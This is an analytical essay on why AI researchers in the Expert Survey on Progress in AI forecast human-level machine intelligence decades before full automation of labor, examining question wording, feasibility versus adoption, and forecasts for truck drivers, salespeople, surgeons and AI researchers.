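# Physical work and the gap between forecasts of human-level machine intelligence and of full labor automation

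## The two questions and the dates researchers gave

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the series since 2016, surveying researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys ask in two ways when machines will be able to outdo people at everything. Some respondents estimate when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others estimate when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, a milestone called full automation of labor (FAOL).

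In 2023 the combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2116.

The forecast dates for human-level machine intelligence and full labor automation are sixty-nine years apart. Jobs more or less consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close together. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal article that reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what explains it.

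### Who answered

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by what they have published. Its first survey, in 2016, drew on two venues and had 352 respondents. For the 2022 survey, it wrote to people with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part. For 2023, it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It sent around 20,000 invitations that year, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, and 2,778 people responded. The most recent survey, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to the announcement of its results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

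The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and somewhat higher in 2016. These rates are ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the rate for the largest mailing lists was about 10%. To limit the share of enthusiasts in the sample, AI Impacts paid people to take part, sent many reminders, and described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were still underrepresented, responding at 84% of the base rate. They tend to expect HLMI sooner than others do, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

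A bigger reservation is that a date like 2116 is an average of educated guesses by people who know how to build AI systems but have no special training in forecasting or in what surgeons and electricians do all day. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines might arrive, and the whole survey takes about 15 minutes.

None of this explains much of the gap, because AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents to the HLMI question and others to the FAOL question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. If the sample leaned towards optimists about AI, both groups would lean the same way, and both dates would be too early. Chance is also a poor explanation, since the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys with published dates for both milestones.

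Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two questions, so none gave a date for both milestones. The gap between 2047 for every task and 2116 for every job is therefore a difference between two groups' answers. The survey cannot show whether individual researchers would defend that gap or be embarrassed by it if they answered both questions.

### What the questions asked

The survey defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition of FAOL has two steps. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The two definitions share nearly every condition.

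*Unaided* means without human help. If software reads a scan and a radiologist checks the reading, the software has not done the radiologist's job in the survey's sense, however much time it saves.

*Better and more cheaply* means that a machine must beat people on both quality and price, not just match them. A robot that wires a house flawlessly for five times an electrician's fee would not qualify, and neither would a program that drafts contracts for pennies but gets them wrong. The wording doesn't specify which people the machine must beat, whether the best surgeon or a typical one, an electrician in Zurich or one in Dhaka. Respondents had to decide for themselves, and their choice could move their answer by many years where the machine is expensive hardware and the local wage is low.

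Both definitions also exclude anything for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", with serving on a jury as the example. A machine might weigh evidence very well and still not be a juror, because a jury is meant to consist of people. The exclusion keeps the milestones from being impossible by definition, but its scope is not specified. One respondent might exempt priests and nannies, while another might count them as jobs that are very hard to automate.

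Newspaper readers are most likely to miss the last condition, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Feasibility means that machines could do the work, and adoption means that they actually do it in place of people. Respondents were therefore to ignore licensing laws, union contracts, customers' habits and the slow replacement of old equipment, which all affect adoption. The FAOL definition likewise refers to machines that "could be built" for any occupation. So 2116 is a forecast of when every job could be automated, not of when people will stop working, and under the survey's definition most people could still have jobs that year.

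For the survey's 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than ..." if it chose to. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL, as Grace and colleagues print them, have no such clause, so a respondent might take them to require working machines or only the knowledge of how to make them. The two readings are much the same for a desk job, but they may differ for a job that needs a new kind of robot.

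The questions were also presented differently. Only people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who got the FAOL question first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher) would become automatable. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it, before giving a date for all occupations.

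### Two ways of asking for a date

A person who is unsure when something will happen has no single date to report, so AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve, in one of two formats.

Researchers answering a fixed-probabilities question estimate in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone has been reached. Someone might answer 5, 20 and 60 years. For a fixed-years question, they estimate the chance that the milestone will have been reached by given future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The same person, with the same beliefs, might answer 25%, 50% and 85%.

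Half of the respondents got each format, and they kept it for the whole survey to avoid confusion. The choice of format was independent of the choice between HLMI and FAOL, so the respondents fall into four groups, one for each pairing of milestone and format.

In 2016, the median raw answers for FAOL were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). These numbers are rounder than the published headline dates, which come from fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaging all the curves, from both formats, into one combined forecast.

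### The dates

The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reach 10% and 50%. The dates for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues. A dash means that the main text of their article, or the AI Impacts announcement for 2024, gives no figure.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 | – | 2138 (or 2136) | 77 years (or 75) |
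| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 (HLMI 1,714; FAOL 774) | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | – | – | – | – |

The 2016 survey has two FAOL dates because the article prints both, 2136 in its main text and 2138 elsewhere. The 2022 survey also has two dates for HLMI, 2059 in the first announcement, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and 2060 in the journal. These differences of a year or two hardly matter next to a gap of seven decades. The title of the 2024 announcement describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", but the announcement gives no year for either milestone.

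The gap has changed from survey to survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved only one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved more than 25 years later. Then, in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT, HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found both of these 2022–2023 shifts statistically significant among respondents who had the fixed-probabilities format. The wider pool of venues in 2023 probably did not cause them, since respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences in the 2022 survey, held very similar opinions to the full sample. The FAOL forecast has moved much more than the HLMI forecast, which is some reason to trust its exact value less, but it was at least 69 years later than HLMI in every survey.

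In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. That gap is only ten years, compared with 69 years between the 50% dates, so the forecasts are much closer for anyone mainly concerned with how early these things might happen. In proportion, though, the gap is about as large at 10% as at 50%. Counting from 2023, HLMI was 4 years away at 10% and 24 years away at 50%, while FAOL was 14 and 93 years away, between three and four times as far at both points. This looks more like the HLMI forecast stretched over a longer period than the HLMI forecast plus a fixed delay for a few jobs that are hard to automate. This comparison is rough because the 10% ratio relies on a rounded figure of four years.

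The combined forecasts also do not represent a consensus, because individual answers to both questions ranged very widely. The 2023 curves have narrower confidence bands than those of 2022 only because more people answered, which made the estimate of the average more precise, and not because researchers had come to agree.

People have tended to cite the HLMI date rather than the FAOL date. The 2022 announcement led with HLMI and left out the FAOL answers, which the announcement itself described as a biased choice because the FAOL dates had been much later in 2016. AI Impacts remarked of the 2023 results that the two questions had got very different answers "as always". In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski proposes pooling the two sets of answers into one forecast, though he is only moderately confident that this is an improvement.

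Grace and colleagues compare the two dates with a few outside estimates, and FAOL looks like the outlier in most of them. They asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had progressed during their time in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Other forecasts based on people's judgment are also closer to HLMI. In 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2039 for a comparable milestone, since lowered to 2031, and the forecasting group Samotsvety had 2043.

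The forecasts from explicit models that Grace and colleagues list, by contrast, run from 2052 to some time after the year 3000, and 2116 is well within that range. The agreement among the judgment-based forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them concern artificial general intelligence or AI that transforms the economy, and neither requires a machine that can do every job. They show that the HLMI answer is the more conventional one. Someone who thinks that people will still be needed for surgery and house wiring decades after machines can do all desk work could accept all of those dates and still say 2116 for FAOL.

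## Do the two definitions describe the same event?

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which job could be left over. Spelled out, that thought becomes a short argument that FAOL cannot come after HLMI:

1. Every occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones.
2. At HLMI, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
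3. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines meet that same standard for the occupation.
4. So at HLMI every occupation is fully automatable, which is what FAOL means.

Grace and colleagues conclude a little more tentatively that reaching HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close.

The argument constrains the forecasts. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, then by any given year FAOL must be at least as probable as HLMI:

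P(FAOL by year *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by year *t*), for every *t*.

The 2023 answers are far from satisfying this. The combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but in the figures Tom Adamczewski lists for AI Impacts, FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051. HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, and FAOL not until 2843.

The survey's designers expected the opposite order. Katja Grace meant "task" very generally, so that any occupation counts as one complicated task. Many tasks belong to no occupation. The survey's list includes playing new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players, and beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. Machines that mastered every task would have mastered every job as well as tasks like these, so the HLMI date should be close to the FAOL date and, if anything, later.

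The questionnaire reflects this intention. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the questions about occupations are headed "HLMI via jobs", as if they were another route to the same milestone. The definition of FAOL even calls an occupation "the task" that machines would carry out. But only the respondents who got the FAOL question read that sentence, and a different group had to decide how much "every task" covers.

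The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, concludes that the contrast between the two dates makes no sense, and would mostly treat 2047 as what researchers think and 2116 as meaningless. If the argument is sound, the contrast does make no sense. Preferring 2047 needs further support, though, because the argument would show only that the two dates are in the wrong order. Someone who trusted the 2116 answer could use the same reasoning to push HLMI back to 2116 or later.

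### What counts as a task

Economists mostly assume that jobs consist of tasks. Daniel Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* describes the "task-based" approach as the dominant framework for studying technology and work. This approach splits each job into tasks and determines whether a machine or a person will do each one.

However, much of what people do at work is hard to put on such a list. A good site manager notices that the delivery is late, guesses that the plasterers will be idle on Thursday, and calls someone without being told to. On a broad reading, a task is anything you could ask someone to do, including "run this building site well until it's finished", so this work still counts. On a narrow reading, a task has a clear description and a clear end point. Machines could then do every task but not all of the site manager's job, and the first step of the argument would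 fail.

AI researchers have a professional reason to favor the narrow reading, since a "task" in machine learning is usually a defined problem with fixed inputs and a score. How well the work is specified also makes a practical difference. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts two attempts to measure how much paid work AI can do. In OpenAI's test, human raters preferred the leading model's work to a professional's in 47% of cases, but the model had detailed specifications, several attempts and human review time. That figure is for a 2025 model and is out of date. The Remote Labor Index instead uses real freelance jobs with the clients' own vague descriptions. A researcher who pictures well-specified work when asked about tasks, and vaguely described work when asked about occupations, will give two different dates.

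People who think about AI for a living do distinguish between automating tasks and automating jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* estimates when AI will be able to do some of its author's own work tasks. For example, it gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to move an article from Google Docs to two websites by mid-2028. It adds that these estimates don't mean the author expects to lose the job by early 2029. This illustrates the distinction only weakly, because the estimates cover just a few tasks and a person's losing a job is different from the job becoming automatable.

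Errors add up over a long job, for people as well as machines. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will get a hundred steps in a row right only 37% of the time, and a person who manages 98% per step will do so only 13% of the time. Because HLMI requires the machine to beat people at every step, it will also do better over the whole job, unless people are better at noticing and repairing mistakes along the way. Whether HLMI rules out that exception depends on whether noticing a mistake counts as a task, which is the same ambiguity again.

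Even if a machine can do each task in a job more cheaply than a person, machines may not do the whole job more cheaply. An electrician does thirty different tasks. Thirty specialized machines might each be cheaper than a person when used all day, but together cost more than the electrician if they sit idle most of the day. This is a real flaw in the argument, though it probably doesn't account for a seventy-year difference between the forecasts.

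One survey question bears on how long FAOL could lag behind HLMI under the narrow reading. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked another group of respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to estimate how soon there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. The 10% gives the narrow reading some support, since it suggests that respondents saw a gap between doing every task and excelling at every profession, though much of that gap may be due to the word "vastly". To thezvi, the 10% makes no sense, because a machine that can do literally everything better is already vastly better.

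The 60% is harder to reconcile with the 69-year gap. A typical respondent in this group gave that chance of machines being *vastly* better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI, while FAOL only requires them to be better and cheaper. That seems hard to square with the view that jobs lag tasks by two generations, though it doesn't strictly contradict the gap, because the distance between two 50% dates is not the same as the expected wait between two events. Respondents also gave a median 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years of HLMI. If it did, the later decades of the gap would see several centuries' worth of progress at today's pace, and throughout that time there would still have to be some job that machines couldn't do better and more cheaply than people.

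### Four jobs under the definitions

The argument is easier to judge with particular jobs in mind, because different clauses decide different cases.

Installing the wiring in a new home is one of the survey's 39 tasks, so AI Impacts clearly meant physical work to count. If machines can pull the cable, find the fault and explain the bill, each better and more cheaply than a person, then an electrician's job can be fully automated. A licensing board might refuse to certify a robot, but that concerns adoption, not feasibility. Only someone who took "every task" to mean every mental task could expect HLMI to arrive while electricians were still beyond automation.

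A chief executive is a harder case. Shareholders might refuse to appoint a machine, and the law might require a human director, but both of these are again obstacles to adoption. Employees might work harder for a boss because the boss is human, but that arguably falls under the exclusion for work where being human is itself an advantage. The rest of the job is judgment about which products to drop, whom to trust and when to sell. HLMI covers that work only if "run this company" is a task. If it is a standing responsibility instead, this is the clearest example of a job that HLMI, read narrowly, would not cover. Researchers also mention this kind of job when asked which occupations will be last to be automated. In the January 2024 preprint of their article, Grace and colleagues list management among the five most common categories of write-in answers to that question.

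The exclusion removes jurors, the survey's own example, from both milestones, but being a juror is hardly an occupation. Being a judge is one, and the wording leaves open whether judges are excluded too. A respondent could exclude them, thinking that a verdict only has authority when a person gives it, or include them, thinking that their job is to apply the law correctly, which a machine might do better.

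Whether a priest's job can be automated depends on how much of it the exclusion covers. Hearing confession may inherently require a human, keeping the parish accounts doesn't, and comforting the sick is arguable. A respondent who sets aside the sacred duties will find priests no harder to automate than social workers, but one who forgets the exclusion may conclude that no machine will ever be a priest. Since FAOL requires *all* occupations to be automatable, that one exception would make it impossible. Susskind offers a parallel in chess. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, yet chess is more popular than ever because people care that a human is playing. Under the survey's definitions, machines can already do the chess professional's job, but many people would balk at calling it automated.

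In practice, the exclusion matters more for FAOL than for HLMI, though its wording is nearly the same in both. "Every occupation" makes people think of roles, including bishop and prime minister, while "every task" makes them think of activities, and few will consider one like granting absolution. So if respondents tend to forget the exclusion, the mistake will mostly push their FAOL forecasts later. Asking them about named jobs first may strengthen the effect.

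### Adoption in place of feasibility

Perhaps the people who got the FAOL question misread it and gave the year when they expect people to actually stop working. If so, the 2116 forecast is about society as well as technology.

The forecast is defensible, since it requires only that people keep doing at least some jobs for about seventy years after machines could do them better and more cheaply. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an informal essay about work after "transformative AI" outperforms people in all cognitive and physical labor, predicts something similar. It expects many societies to reserve some positions permanently for humans, possibly including judges, legislators and military commanders. It also expects robots to take decades to spread through low-wage countries, where human labor stays cheap. Thezvi similarly argues that if researchers expect people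 to bar AI from at least one job that employs at least one person, that alone could explain the difference between the forecasts.

Competition would shorten the delay for some jobs. A firm that automates everything except its chief executive has a human bottleneck, and a rival without one may drive it out of the market. But courts and churches have no such rivals, so the jobs there could delay *full* adoption indefinitely.

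Some of the wording suggests adoption and some suggests feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds more like a description of an economy than "high-level machine intelligence" does. In the AI Impacts questionnaire, the fixed-years version asks how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen", where the HLMI version asks whether HLMI "exists". But the definition of FAOL refers to machines that "could be built". FAOL respondents also read the instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption twice, the second time shortly before they gave their FAOL date, while HLMI respondents read it once. A FAOL respondent who gave a date for adoption must have missed or disregarded both reminders. In a fifteen-minute survey many people probably did, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

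Because of price, the line between feasibility and adoption is less clear than the instruction suggests. Susskind points out that some robots already fold laundry more productively than people, yet hiring a cleaner costs far less than buying such a robot. He also argues that people would keep some work even if machines were more productive at everything. Machines would be most valuable where their lead is greatest, so using them elsewhere would give up more than it gained, just as Lionel Messi shouldn't quit football for knitting even if he were the world's fastest knitter. People would be cheaper than machines, at market prices, in the work they kept. Both definitions require machines to do the work "more cheaply than human workers", so strictly speaking neither FAOL nor HLMI would have arrived. A careful economist could therefore give a very late date for FAOL, but should then give an equally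 late date for HLMI.

There is little direct evidence that respondents mixed up the two. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say that, from their experience of testing questions, it seemed possible that people read FAOL as requiring adoption, or counted physical manipulation for occupations but not for tasks. They give no numbers, and the passage is missing from the journal version. There may be better evidence in the responses to the 2022 questionnaire, which had optional boxes after both sets of questions for comments on how respondents had interpreted them and which considerations had mattered. A few dozen remarks like "I assumed unions would slow this down" would help considerably to settle the matter. The main text of the journal article, which covers the 2022 survey, doesn't report these comments.

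### A disruption to science

Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, so people who got the FAOL question could allow for wars, pandemics and bans. If they did, they would have given later dates even if the two milestones were the same event.

The published curves show how much disruption this would take. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and let *D* be the chance of a major disruption by year *t*. The event can happen with or without a disruption, so its overall probability is at least its probability in the undisrupted case multiplied by the chance of that case:

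P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ (1 − *D*) × P(HLMI by *t*, given no disruption).

FAOL has a 10% chance of arriving by 2037. In Adamczewski's figures for AI Impacts, HLMI reaches 20% by 2031, so its chance is higher than that by 2037. The inequality then holds only if *D* is more than 50%, which means that researchers answering in 2023 would have to have thought it more likely than not that a disaster would set back world science within fourteen years. In 2051, FAOL reaches 20% and HLMI is already past 50%, so *D* must be above 60%. These figures are rough because they come from averages over two groups of people. They are also minimums, because a disruption that merely delayed the milestone by a few years would have to be even more likely.

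Nothing else in the survey suggests that AI researchers are this pessimistic. When AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a hundred years, the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. Those answers don't cover other disruptions, such as nuclear war or a collapse in the supply of chips, but such events would have to be very likely to account for the difference.

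Some people hold views that make the no-disruption clause matter a great deal. One reader commented under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results that AI could kill everyone before anyone gets to observe HLMI or FAOL. A political halt to AI research might also count as a disruption, but the gap was already more than seventy years in 2016, before PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, existed.

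The explanation also requires the FAOL group to have thought of disasters unprompted and lowered their probabilities accordingly. Most people asked when a technology will arrive don't start with the chance that civilization will collapse. The missing clause may account for a few years of the gap, and AI Impacts could find out how many by adding the same sentence to half of the FAOL questionnaires.

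### Reluctance to put machines in charge

Automating every occupation means automating managers, generals and heads of government. Once machines do all of that work better than people, and competition pushes everyone to use them, it isn't obvious what people would still control. On this explanation, some researchers think of AI as a tool that people will always direct, and they find a world without human decision-makers so hard to accept that they forecast FAOL for a century after their own lifetimes.

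Some experts do hold this view of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters, one seeing AI as a "controllable tool" and the other as an "uncontrollable agent". The participants least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) associates the tool view with a low p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Answers to the 2023 ESPAI may reflect the same attitude. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and the only trait with a median answer below "even chance" was taking actions to attain power.

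But HLMI should provoke the same reluctance. "Every task" includes deciding whom to hire and whether to go to war, and a machine that does all of this better than people is at least as threatening as one that can fill every job. Reluctance can explain the gap only if researchers feel it when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. That is possible, since "occupation" brings to mind a president and "task" a spreadsheet. The explanation then depends on researchers reading "task" narrowly, and that reading alone could lead them to forecast a later date for FAOL.

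AI researchers also don't seem especially reluctant to acknowledge possible bad outcomes. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Between 38% and 51% of the ESPAI respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Researchers willing to report such views would presumably also be willing to predict an early date for the automation of chief executives.

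This claim can be tested. AI Impacts asked all respondents, including those who gave dates for FAOL, how likely HLMI was to turn out extremely badly, and it has published the anonymized answers. If reluctance caused the late dates, FAOL respondents who saw little danger in AI should have put full automation much later than those who saw a lot, and the difference should be much smaller among HLMI respondents.

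## When researchers expect truck drivers, salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers to be automatable

Everyone in the FAOL group gave dates for four jobs before giving one for all jobs. AI Impacts (2022) put these "present-day occupations" in a single grid, in the order truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and respondents filled in three numbers for each. The same people therefore dated all four jobs, although the HLMI and FAOL dates come from different groups. Respondents who gave surgeons an earlier date than AI researchers could see both rows when they answered.

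### The answers in 2016

The table shows the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), with HLMI for comparison. The first three columns of numbers come from the fixed-probabilities question and the last three from the fixed-years question.

| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
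| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

Researchers put the jobs in the same order under both question formats, with truck drivers first and AI researchers last. Under both, they gave truck drivers an even chance of becoming automatable within ten years. The forecasts differed more for jobs expected to become automatable later. Researchers who got the fixed-probabilities question gave AI researchers an even chance within 50 years, while those who got the fixed-years question gave them 10% over the same period. The AI researcher forecast is therefore the least reliable of the four, and quoting it without naming the question format would be misleading.

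The abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives even chances of automation by 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail and 2053 for surgery. These combined forecasts average the two formats. The abstract gives no date for AI researchers, but a supplementary table has forecasts split by where respondents took their first degree. People who had studied in Europe gave AI researchers an even chance of automation within 80 years, those from Asia within 109 and those from North America within 124, which puts the dates between 2096 and 2140. For surgeons, the regional forecasts ranged from 31 to 46 years. The regional groups were small, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, but each group put AI researchers decades after surgeons.

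### What had changed by 2023

Grace and colleagues show the 2022 and 2023 dates for the four jobs only as points on charts, but their text and the order of the points narrow the dates down considerably. All four jobs had earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. But compared with 2016, the dates were later for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons, and earlier only for AI researchers.

In 2023, respondents gave salespeople and truck drivers an even chance of being automatable by dates in the 2030s, with salespeople now slightly earlier. They expected surgeons to be automatable later than 2053, the date given in 2016. They also expected computers to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, before surgeons were automatable; VentureBeat reported that they expected this in 27 years. The date for AI researchers was later still, but before 2116, the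 date for all occupations.

To test whether opinions had shifted between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means of only the fixed-probabilities answers, leaving out the most extreme answers at both ends. An ordinary mean would be useless because they recorded "never" as 100 million years in the 2023 data.

| Occupation | Combined 50% date, 2016 | Combined 50% date, 2023 | Shift from 2022 to 2023, trimmed mean | 95% interval for the shift |
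|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | 2030s | 0.1 years later | 2.7 later to 2.4 earlier |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 2030s | 3.5 years earlier | 1.0 to 5.9 earlier |
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | 5.9 years earlier | 0.3 to 11.6 earlier |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | after surgeon, before 2116 | 21.8 years earlier | 8.6 to 35.1 earlier |

The expected date for automating AI researchers moved by far the most. AI Impacts puts the change at about 25 years on the combined forecast. The evidence for a shift in the surgeon date is borderline, because Grace and colleagues ran 39 of these tests, and about two would have come out as significant as the surgeon result even if nobody had changed their mind. There is no sign of a shift for truck drivers.

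The new conferences in the 2023 sample don't explain these shifts. For each of the four jobs, respondents from the original two conferences and those from the added venues gave dates within half a year of each other. A likelier cause is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. ChatGPT writes code and drafts text, which is much of an AI researcher's work, but it provided little evidence about automating truck driving. If that is the reason, it was sensible for respondents to bring forward their forecast for AI researchers. They moved it more than twenty years closer, but still expected that job to be the last of the four to become automatable.

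The fixed-years answers for 2022 are less encouraging about the easier jobs. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), a data firm's summary of that survey, gives truck drivers a 90% chance within fifty years, salespeople 80% and surgeons 50%. Truck drivers and salespeople had both had higher chances in 2016. (HolonIQ's note says that half of surgeon roles may be automated within five decades, which is a misreading. The 50% is the chance that machines could do the whole job, and it doesn't imply that half the surgeons will be gone.)

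Researchers were also less confident in 2023 than in 2016 that salespeople would be automatable within twenty years, despite seven more years of AI progress. In Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, the median fixed-years respondent in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2043. The median in 2016 was 60% for the same twenty-year horizon. The middle half of the 2023 answers ranged from 30% to 90%, even though sales is one of the two easier jobs on the list to automate.

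### What each job demands

Driving a truck takes long stretches of attention, fast perception and fairly coarse control of a machine that already has its own motor. Drivers need their hands more when they stop to strap down a load or change a tire. The survey's definition covers the whole occupation, so a truck that only drives itself from depot to depot does not count as replacing the driver.

A retail salesperson talks to customers, persuades them a little, knows the stock, and fetches and folds things. Two of the survey's narrow tasks resemble parts of this job. In 2016, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of folding laundry as well as a clothing store employee within 5.5 years, and of handling telephone banking as well as a human operator within 6 years. The median for the salesperson's whole job was 13.5 years, which makes sense because a job should take longer to automate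 than its parts.

Surgery requires precise handling of soft, wet tissue that moves and bleeds. It is the only one of the four jobs that depends mainly on manual skill, so the late date researchers give for surgeons may partly reflect how hard they think manual work is to automate.

But surgeons also have to decide whether to operate at all, and what to do when the patient's anatomy doesn't match the scan. A researcher could expect robots to have steadier hands than any surgeon within ten years and still answer "40 years" because of those decisions. Safety could also push the date back. If a robot in a clothes shop fetches the wrong size one time in a hundred, the customer sends it back, but a surgical robot with the same error rate could kill people. To show that it was better than surgeons, its makers would need evidence on complications that most surgeons see only a few times in a career.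 Respondents may also have considered whether patients would consent to a machine, which is a matter of adoption. The answers don't show how much each of these considerations affected the date for surgeons. Plastering or tailoring would have been a cleaner test of manual difficulty because mistakes do less harm, but the four jobs don't include any manual work of that kind.

An AI researcher reads papers, picks a question, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the results. Outside robotics, this work doesn't involve handling physical objects. It happens on computers, where a machine can test an idea and often get the result quickly.

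Surgeons and AI researchers come last in the ranking, although their high pay, considered alone, should make them automatable sooner. Machines have to be cheaper as well as better, and a machine could cost a great deal and still undercut a surgeon or an AI researcher, while a robot salesperson would have to compete with a shop assistant's wage. Respondents must therefore have thought that doing the work well was much harder in those two jobs, or else they ignored the price condition.

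### The desk job comes last

Researchers expect AI research to be automatable later than surgery, even though it involves almost no physical work. They can therefore give a job a very late date for reasons unrelated to manual work, which counts against the view that they date full automation so late because physical work is harder to automate than mental work. They may still consider manual work hard to automate, and might have given plumbers a later date than either surgeons or AI researchers.

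Respondents also gave a later date for AI researchers than for HLMI, which is inconsistent because "every task" includes the tasks of AI research. In 2016, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and the automation of AI researchers a 50% chance within 50. The fixed-years answers were further apart, with a 30% chance that machines could do everything within 40 years but a 10% chance that they could do this one job within 50. AI Impacts pointed out the inconsistency when it published the results.

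The contradiction is sharpest among researchers who had studied in Asia. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI within 30 years, but an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher only within 109. For North Americans, the figures were 74 and 124 years. The Asian respondents were the most optimistic about HLMI, yet they were less optimistic than the Europeans about automating their own job.

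By 2023, the combined forecast also put surgeons after HLMI, so two of the four jobs now come after the point at which machines can supposedly do everything. In 2016, it had put surgeons eight years before HLMI, as it should. The HLMI date then moved earlier, to 2047, while the date for surgeons moved later, past 2053.

AI researchers are a more informative case than surgeons because several of the usual explanations for the gap don't apply. AI research requires no patient consent or licensing board approval, and an AI company would immediately use a machine that was a cheaper and better researcher, so confusing feasibility with adoption should make little difference to the forecast. Being human is also no obvious advantage in the job. The most plausible remaining explanation is that respondents read "task" narrowly, so that machines could do every well-defined piece of research and still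 be unable to run a research program.

Some of the survey's narrow tasks support that reading. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, do the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Respondents expected this before HLMI, and so well before the automation of the AI researcher's job. Those forecasts are compatible, because in the narrow task someone else has already chosen the question, and a good part of a researcher's skill lies in choosing questions and knowing which results to distrust. AI Impacts warned readers about this kind of comparison in 2017, noting that a "math researcher" should come later than the narrow task of "math research". This explains why the job comes after the paper, but not why it comes after HLMI, which covers every task and so would include choosing questions if that counts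 as a task.

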